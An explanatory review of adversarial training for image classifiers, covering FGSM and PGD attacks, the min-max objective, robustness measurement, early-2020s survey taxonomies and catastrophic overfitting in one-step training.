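# Adversarial training for robustness: the reviews of the early 2020s, the methods, how claims are tested, and what stayed unsolved

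## What adversarial training is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it makes fewer mistakes when attacked. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck".

Such a network computes a score for every label from the pixel values and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with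 respect to the pixels to find which small changes to the picture would raise the loss, and make those changes.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the images correctly when random noise had made the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including ones trained on a different half of the data, also misclassified many of the adversarial images.

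An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows about the model. Researchers usually measure the size of a change with an ℓp norm of the difference between the original and altered inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed.

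The choice of norm determines which changes to an image are allowed. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If these are on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every one by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 96. Shifting a single value by 0.5 makes a change of size 0.5 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore permits only the first change, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits only the second.

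A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. In their survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) treat this as the proper setting for a test, because the aim is to measure the model's worst-case performance. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but can send it inputs and observe the outputs, or can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the altered images against the real target.

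### Why small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use only a linear model to explain why an imperceptible change to an input can affect a good classifier. If the model's score is the weighted sum w·x, adding a change η to the input x shifts the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker shifts the score most by changing every component of x by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If x has n components and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by ε × m × n.

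A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. If each has a weight of size 0.01 and an attack changes each by 8/255, each change shifts the output by only about 0.0003. When all the changes push the output in the same direction, the total shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, which can easily decide between two classes. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. The attack is strong because it aligns thousands of tiny changes, and its effect grows with the number of inputs.

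Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The arithmetic above should therefore apply, at least roughly, to small changes in a deep network's input.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the data after an attacker has done the worst that the threat model permits:

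$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this expression, L is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered input x + δ, whose correct label is still y. The set S contains every allowed change, for example all δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most 8/255. The inner maximisation searches S for the change that raises the loss most. E averages this highest loss over pairs of inputs and labels from the data distribution D, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make the average small.

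The formula comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that seeks solutions that stay good when the data shift within stated limits. Two 2015 papers applied it to training neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, set out the min-max problem and trained on altered inputs alone, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean and altered inputs equal weight. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, showed that earlier methods solved the same problem approximately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still presents the min-max problem, a two-player game between attacker and defender, as the starting point for numerous algorithms.

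The objective's weakness is that it maximises L, which only stands in for the attacker's goal of a wrong label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten classes in which a change that leaves the label correct has a higher loss than one that makes it wrong. The first change spreads the probability almost evenly but leaves the correct class slightly ahead at just over 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3. The second puts a wrong class just above 0.5 and the correct one just below, for a loss of only about 0.69. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and misses the adversarial example.

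### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly in reasonable time, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which treats the loss as linear around x and takes one full-size step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the linear example with the gradient in place of the weight vector. The step uses the gradient's sign because the budget is ℓ∞. For an ℓ2 budget, as Shaham and colleagues noted, the best single step follows the gradient itself, and for an ℓ1 budget it changes only the one or few inputs with the largest gradient.

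FGSM made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data for MNIST, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, but their method of finding those examples was slow. Using FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on freshly made FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise of the same size as a control, the error stayed at 86% or more, as expected, because random signs tend to cancel out.

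A loss surface that bends within the budget defeats a single straight step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the result to the allowed set after each step, which for an ℓ∞ budget just means clipping every value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

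Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard choice with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017; it appeared at a conference in 2018). They based their case on an experiment with the loss surface. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. They granted that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

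### The training loop, and why it works at all

With PGD as the attack, one round of adversarial training goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run the chosen number of PGD steps on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.
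6. Draw the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it afresh, since the network has changed.

Every PGD step costs another pass forward and backward through the network, which is why training of this kind is slow.

Step 5 conceals an assumption. The worst change δ* depends on the weights, so once the weights move, a different change may be worst. The loop ignores this and treats the attacked image as if it were a fixed training image. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives the justification. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

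$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*},\, y)$$

Near the current weights, the worst-case loss and the loss at δ* agree to first order, so one can treat δ* as a constant when differentiating.

Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Many of their units have kinks where no derivative exists, though Mądry and colleagues dismissed this problem because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still holds within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against that particular example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), however, argues that for networks with kinks, a valid direction requires a truly optimal inner solution, and that a wrong point can give a gradient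 of zero, which stalls training.

Mądry and colleagues also made an error when they inferred from the theorem that a step against the gradient at *any* worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The inference can fail when several changes to the input tie for worst. Suppose a network has two weights, and two equally damaging changes have loss gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient lowers the loss for the first change but raises it for the second, so the worst-case loss rises, however small the step. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for such shared directions, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks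 with the common combination of ReLU units and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues conceded that current theory cannot explain why, so the case for PGD training rests more on its results than on the theorem.

### Mądry's experiments

A trained classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated.

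For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took a residual network, a common design for image recognition, and made its layers ten times wider. They trained it with seven PGD steps of size 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. For comparison they trained the same network on clean images and on FGSM examples. White-box attacks on the 10,000 test images gave these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
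|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the strongest attack in the table from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. The network trained on FGSM examples did very well against one-step attacks but not against attacks with more steps. Greater width also helped, since the same network at its normal width reached only 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under a 20-step attack. The wide network kept 64.2% accuracy against a black-box attacker who built PGD examples on a separately trained copy.

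Accuracy was much higher on MNIST. A small network, trained with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts. But this robustness relied on MNIST digits being nearly black and white. The network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each did little more than cut off pixel values below a threshold, which erases small changes to dark pixels. This doesn't work on photographs, so CIFAR-10 is a better guide to what the method can do. Four years later, Bai and colleagues called accuracy of around 45% on CIFAR-10 "far from satisfactory".

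### Upper and lower bounds

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so the failures it finds are real, but it can miss others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. In the last row of the table, stronger attacks on the same network lower this bound from 56.1% to 50.0% and then to 45.8%. The tester cannot tell from the attacks alone whether the bound has reached the true value.

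A lower bound needs a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the network's label for a given input. If someone could certify 3,000 of the 10,000 test images as correctly and safely classified, the true robust accuracy of Mądry's network would lie between 30% and 45.8%. No attack has broken the images in that gap and no proof has covered them, so either the attack or the proof method may be too weak. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) places adversarial training among the empirical defences, which rest on tests, and contrasts it with certified defences. One certified defence, convex relaxation, encloses everything the network could output in a larger but simpler set and checks that set. Another, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a statistical guarantee.

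The upper bound that an attack gives on a model's robust accuracy can be far too high because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients point attacks in the wrong direction or stall them even though adversarial examples still exist. To make results from different groups comparable, researchers commonly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020 as a standard test for image classifiers.

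## What the reviews of the early 2020s covered and concluded

Bai and colleagues observed that most later researchers kept the design and settings of Mądry and colleagues' procedure and changed one part, such as the attack, the loss or the data. Four groups reviewed the resulting literature between 2020 and 2022. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, treated adversarial training as one defence among several. Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote what they believed to be the first survey of adversarial training alone. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2022) published a systematic review, *Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning*, and Qian, Huang and colleagues (2022) published a more theoretical one, *A survey of robust adversarial training in pattern recognition*.

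### Scope and search

Silva and Najafirad's review had the broadest scope. They classified both attacks on a finished model and attacks that corrupt its training data, and they covered white-box methods, black-box methods and physical attacks such as stickers on road signs. They described nine white-box attacks individually because they regarded attacks as the basis of strong defences. Bai and colleagues covered only image classifiers under ℓp budgets, with training and test images from the same distribution, and did not explain how they chose the papers they reviewed.

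Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud wrote a systematic review, which means that they fixed their search terms and selection rules and published them. They used Engineering Village, which searches 14 databases of engineering literature and patents. They looked for papers that mentioned a neural network, adversarial training or a near-synonym, a word for defence, and adversarial examples or a near-synonym. The search returned 238 papers, of which they kept 78. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, date from 2016 to 2021, and offer a new solution or an improvement. They excluded other reviews, other kinds of defence, and papers whose real goal was to solve a problem in another field.

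The rule about new solutions favours papers that propose a method over papers that test or question one. Bai and colleagues relied on several papers of the second kind. In three of these, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-tested a method called adversarial logit pairing and found a fault in its training objective, Rice and colleagues studied overfitting, and Pang and colleagues examined how much basic training settings contribute to reported gains. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud cite none of the three, although their 78 papers include one on logit pairing itself.

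### How they sorted the methods

The reviewers disagreed most visibly over regularisation, the practice of adding a term to the loss that penalises an unwanted property of the network. Silva and Najafirad treated it as an alternative to adversarial training, dividing what they called robust optimisation into adversarial training, regularisation and certified defences.

They distinguish adversarial training from certified defences by how each handles the inner maximisation. Suppose the worst allowed change to a picture gives a loss of 2.0. PGD may find only a change with a loss of 1.5, while a certification method may prove that no allowed change exceeds 3.0. Adversarial training lowers the 1.5, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the true worst case may stay at 2.0 if the attack keeps missing it. Certified training lowers the 3.0, an upper bound, and once that falls below 2.0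 the worst case must fall too. If the proven bound drops below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so the prediction stays correct. Silva and Najafirad noted that exact solutions are slow, and one of the exact methods in their catalogue works only on networks of up to a few hundred units.

Bai and colleagues treated regularisation as part of adversarial training and made it the first of six branches. In the second, curriculum training, the attack grows stronger as training proceeds. Ensemble methods use adversarial examples generated from several networks, and methods with an adaptive ε set a separate perturbation limit for each image. Of the remaining two branches, one adds unlabelled data and the other reduces the computation needed for the attack. A seventh heading, "other variants", covers the remaining methods, including changes to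 the network itself.

Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud sorted adversarial training methods first by the attack that generates the training examples. They placed regularisation under PGD training, alongside curriculum, adaptive, efficient and semi-supervised training. These are five of the six branches used by Bai and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues gave the sixth, ensembles, its own category.

For Qian and colleagues gradient regularisation was the general framework for understanding adversarial training, and so no longer one family of methods. Kaizhu Huang, one of the group, had worked on the idea before: Lyu and Huang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, had proposed a family of penalties on the gradient of the loss. The link follows from treating the loss as linear within the budget, as FGSM does. Under an ℓ∞ budget the worst change is then the FGSM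 step, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's components. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is on the gradient's Euclidean length instead. To this approximation, adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, which is a reasonable explanation of why it works.

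The linear approximation has limits. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples withstood that one-step attack but not PGD. Bai and colleagues describe 2019 experiments in which Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss under attack departs from the linear prediction and found smaller departures in more robust networks. The gradient interpretation therefore best fits networks that training has already made robust.

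Two years later, *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described adversarial training as a single general algorithm and sorted papers by which part of it they change, rather than by family of methods. The parts are the data, the network, and the training configuration (loss, labels, weights and learning rate). Of the five schemes, this one is closest to the choices that someone training a model has to make. The table compares the schemes on those choices, with a dash where a scheme has no separate category for one.

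| Choice | Silva and Najafirad | Bai and colleagues | Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud | Qian and colleagues (framework) | Zhao, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Adversarial training | Ensemble; adaptive ε; efficient | FGSM; PGD, with adaptive and efficient training; other attacks; generative models; ensembles | Norm and budget fix the penalty | Adversarial data enhancement |
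| Loss | Regularisation; certified defences | Adversarial regularisation | Adversarial regularisation, under PGD | Gradient regularisation | Training configurations: loss and labels |
| Data | — | Semi- and unsupervised | Semi- and unsupervised, under PGD | — | Extra, generated or augmented data |
| Schedule | — | Curriculum | Curriculum, under PGD | — | Training configurations: weights and learning rate |
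| Architecture | Bayesian approach, outside the main three | Some of the "other variants" | Recorded for each method, but no category | — | Network design |

Some placements are debatable. Bai and colleagues put ensemble training in the attack row because the extra networks supply more varied adversarial examples, which they saw as a better approximation to the inner maximisation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues file it under network design. In the 2024 scheme, the attack also counts as a kind of data because adversarial examples are training examples. The surveys of 2021 and 2024 therefore list rather different papers under "data".

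The architecture row changed most. In 2021, new activation functions and different final layers were grouped with the leftovers. By 2024, network design made up a third of the classification scheme and covered activation functions, normalisation layers, dropout, depth, transformers and diffusion models.

### What they agreed on, and how far the agreement counts

The first shared finding is that researchers trained models on very few types of attack. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud concluded that research centred on FGSM and PGD, and their methods table supports this, listing 53 of the 78 papers under one or both. Three of the attacks that Silva and Najafirad describe at length (L-BFGS, the saliency-map attack and the attack of Carlini and Wagner) appear as training attacks in only two papers combined. These attacks take many steps or heavy computation for each image, and training has to repeat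 the attack on every batch.

The other conclusions concern generalisation, meaning how well a trained network does on inputs it has not met. Bai and colleagues separated three kinds.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean test images, known as standard generalisation. Bai and colleagues reported that researchers disagree about why. Some hold that robustness and clean accuracy inherently conflict, while others point out that the classes in common datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to have both. Bai and colleagues leaned towards the second view. They called the trade-off a possible limitation of adversarial training as a method, and looked beyond it for other methods.

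Robust generalisation is accuracy on test images under the kind of attack used in training. Networks are far less accurate on these images than on attacked training images. Bai and colleagues judged this overfitting more severe than in ordinary deep learning, and the usual remedies less useful, except for stopping training early. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud also put generalisation and overfitting first among the common problems.

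The third kind, generalisation to unseen attacks, was the least studied. Adversarial training fixes the norm and the budget in advance, so an attacker can use another norm or a larger budget. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied this "only occasionally", and suggested that this was partly because nobody yet understood adversarial examples well enough.

Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud came to nearly the same conclusion a year later, in nearly the same words. The two reviews are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, even though the later search was systematic. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud cite the earlier survey, share most of its categories, and include all 33 publications from its results table among their 78. They more than doubled the number of papers and replaced Bai and colleagues' impression with a count. They did not test the findings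 on a separate literature, and the selection rule described above had already removed some of the most critical work.

### Why the results table of Bai and colleagues is no ranking

Bai and colleagues' table of robust accuracies for those 33 publications is the one most open to misuse. The figures range from 20.31% to 90.03%, but the highest does not necessarily indicate the best method, because the tests differ in attack, budget, dataset and network. Changing any one of these can alter a result more than most methods do.

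Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a measured accuracy about ten points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM. The attacks in the table range from FGSM, used for two CIFAR-10 entries (62.18% and 50.50%), to PGD with 1,000 steps.

Budgets vary even more, from 0.005 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the ensemble methods used the same type of network on CIFAR-10. The table lists one at 52.40% with a budget of 0.01 and the other at 46.30% with a budget of 0.09, so the lower-scoring model may well be more robust. The datasets include MNIST, where nearly black and white digits make 90% attainable, and a small version of ImageNet with many more classes than CIFAR-10, where the entry is 20.31%.

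The largest group of rows that match in all four respects has four members, which share a wide residual network, CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and 20-step PGD. Their accuracies under attack are 45.80%, 47.98%, 50.03% and 73.38%. Even these results can't be compared fairly, because the table omits the step size, the number of restarts and the training schedule. The highest result is more than 20 points above the next under nominally equal conditions, so it needs a stronger test before anyone credits the method. The table also omits clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of it was lost in exchange for robustness.

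Some entries are doubtful. The benchmark row lists the 45.80% of Mądry and colleagues under a ResNet-50, but the figure belongs to their widened network. Another row gives a budget of 0.3 on ImageNet, which is probably a mistake, since it is nearly ten times 8/255 and plainly visible in a photograph.

The oddest entry in the table is for TRADES, a 2019 method that changes the loss. It lists 84.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. Compared with the benchmark's 45.80%, that would cut the error rate from 54.2% to 16.0%, a reduction of about 70%. But in the text, Bai and colleagues put the reduction relative to PGD training at 10%. Both figures can be right only if the two rows of the table are not comparable.

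Bai and colleagues also cautioned in their conclusion, citing Pang and colleagues, that many improvements were "less effective than claimed" and owed much to basic settings such as the training schedule and early stopping. If so, some of the gains attributed to new methods in the table come from settings that are not listed there.

### How much space testing received

The early reviews said little about testing, although results in this field depend heavily on how a defence is tested. Silva and Najafirad listed three contributions for their survey, none of them about testing, though they did name gradient masking as a category of defence. Bai and colleagues gave testing one short paragraph, in which they asked for strong white-box attacks and named PGD as the common choice. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud had no heading for it. Neither of the last two reviews cited AutoAttack, although it came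 out in 2020.

Unlike the others in this group, Qian and colleagues named robustness evaluation as one of their three main concerns, with interpretability and robust generalisation. A Chinese-language review, *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (2023), covers generating adversarial examples and training on them, then the datasets and attacks that researchers use for testing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' list of attacks includes some used for testing, such as Square and Fast Adaptive Boundary, two of the four in AutoAttack. They also acknowledged that attack strength and architecture affect measured accuracy, but they used this mainly to sort training methods.

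### Concerns added and dropped after 2022

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues named four challenges for adversarial training in practice: catastrophic overfitting, fairness, performance trade-offs and time. Bai and colleagues had already discussed the last two at length, covering both lost clean accuracy and efficiency, and had reported that PGD training takes between three and 30 times as long as ordinary training.

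Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks during training with a one-step attack. Bai and colleagues discussed it as a drawback of the faster methods. Its later treatment as a separate challenge makes sense once people rely on one-step training to save time, because the collapse can undo the whole benefit.

Fairness was the main addition. Adversarial training can make a network much more robust on some classes than on others, and an average over all classes hides the difference. Evidence of this was available earlier, in a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud included that paper among the 78 they selected, but they classified it by its attack, PGD, which made its concern with fairness easy to miss. Their conclusions do not mention fairness.

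Three of the problems that Bai and colleagues stressed are absent from the four challenges of 2024. One is the gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing, which is distinct from catastrophic overfitting. Another is the lack of a guarantee that a PGD-trained network is robust. The third is unseen attacks, which remained a problem, since another survey, *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks*, is entirely about them.

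Two surveys from 2025 again treat adversarial training as part of a broader subject, as Silva and Najafirad did. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) aims to match defences of every kind to the attacks they counter. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) covers large image models used as a base for many tasks. Its section on robust training returns to robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, and to fairness, with a method that adjusts the training attack for each class to protect the least robust one. It also reports that adversarial training can make a model perform worse on some natural images that differ from its training data, even without an attacker, a problem the early reviews had barely considered.

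## Choosing the strength of the training attack

Setting up the inner maximisation means choosing the number and size of the gradient steps, the starting point, the perturbation budget, any schedule for changing these, and the network that supplies the gradients. These choices account for most of the compute used in adversarial training. Some of the settings that need the least compute fail completely, and the failure does not show in the training loss.

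### What an attack step costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass through the network per update. Ten-step PGD adds one pass for each step, so every update takes eleven passes, compared with two for FGSM.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured training times that fit this count. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. An epoch (one run through the training set) took 13 seconds with one pass per update, 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD. The ratio of these times, 1 to 1.9 to 8.0, is close to the ratio of passes, 1 to 2 to 8. At this rate, ten-step PGD would take about 144 seconds.

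The steps must also be long enough. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and a random start puts a pixel 8/255 below its original value, while the worst change lies 8/255 above it. The attack then has to move the pixel by 16/255. Ten steps of 1.6/255 cover that distance, and the seven steps of 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used cover 14/255. Three steps of 2/255 cover only 6/255, so they cannot reach the edge of the budget even from the original image.

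Attacks that need less computation shorten training by less than one would expect from the best-known figures. Wong and colleagues used a one-step attack to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, whereas the original PGD code took 83 hours on their hardware. But they also used a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic, far fewer epochs, and a learning rate that rises once and then falls. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Those changes cut the time by a factor of about 280, and the one-step attack cut it by a further factor of 2.8.

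### Training with a single step

Many researchers dismissed one-step training because FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues addressed this problem with "free" adversarial training (Free-AT), which uses the same backward pass to compute gradients for the weights and the pixels. Computing the pixel gradient this way takes almost no extra computation. Free-AT trains on the same batch several times in a row, and after each pass it updates the weights and moves the attack by one full-size step. It divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats to limit the total computation.

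Wong and colleagues noticed that Free-AT starts its attack on each new batch from the change left over from the previous batch. That change has nothing to do with the new images, so they guessed that any non-zero starting point would do. Their own method, often called Fast-AT, moves each image to a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step from there, and clips the result back into the budget. They compared variants on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and tested each with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts:

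| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's change | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free-AT, eight repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
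| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Adding a random start to FGSM training, which was ineffective without it, brought it within five points of PGD training in about a sixth of the time. To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST and computed their exact robustness with a solver that covers every allowed change. At a budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Fast-AT matched Free-AT at a budget of 2/255 (43.4% against 43.3%) and trained in 12 hours instead of 52.

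Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM either changes a value by the full budget, up or down, or leaves it alone, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by altering PGD training to push every value to the edge of the budget too. The altered version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety could not be essential.

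They proposed instead that the random start works by shortening the change. A step that begins at a random point often runs over the edge, and the clipping cuts it back. For a step size α of up to twice the budget ε, the typical change to one value (its root mean square) is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With α = 1.25ε, which Wong and colleagues recommended, this comes to 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. If the shorter length explains Fast-AT's performance, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well, and it reached 45.4% robust accuracy against Fast-AT's 45.6%. Plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached only 36.4%, even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped training early in all three cases to measure the network at its best.

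On this account, a random start raises the budget at which training fails but does not prevent the failure. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255, and FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, Fast-AT ended with zero robust accuracy.

### How the collapse unfolds

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it using gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the image's perturbation budget. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated.

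For roughly the first 22 epochs of FGSM training at 8/255, the one-step attack was nearly as strong as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then, within about one epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Pan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* and saved the network many times per epoch. An epoch has about 380 batches, so the saved copies show the order of events within it.

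The loss surface becomes more curved before the model loses any robustness. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. On a curved surface, a full-size step can overshoot the peak and land where the loss is lower than at the start. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls training images whose loss falls under an FGSM attack "abnormal adversarial examples" and reports that a few of them appear before robustness collapses.

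Training then makes the bend worse, because each update treats the FGSM image as the worst case. The network can lower its loss by becoming accurate only at the distance where FGSM lands. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) calls this epsilon overfitting. One of its collapsed networks, trained at 8/255, remained accurate against an FGSM step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply against a smaller step of 2/255 along the same line.

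In Pan's run, the network then lost most of its robustness within 100 batches, as accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval, because the FGSM images had become so harmless that the network was in effect training on clean images. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median one, and these tended to be images on which the correct class had only a narrow lead.

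Attacking a few training images with PGD exposes the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on a single batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped. But the attack used for this check has to be strong enough. In one case of gradient masking, Pan used three PGD steps of 2/255, and accuracy appeared to climb to 86% while a ten-step attack was breaking the same network.

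Stopping training at the collapse also gives a poor network. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a network trained using FGSM without a random start, and stopped in time, had 38.9% robust accuracy and only 71.1% clean accuracy, because it had missed the rest of its training.

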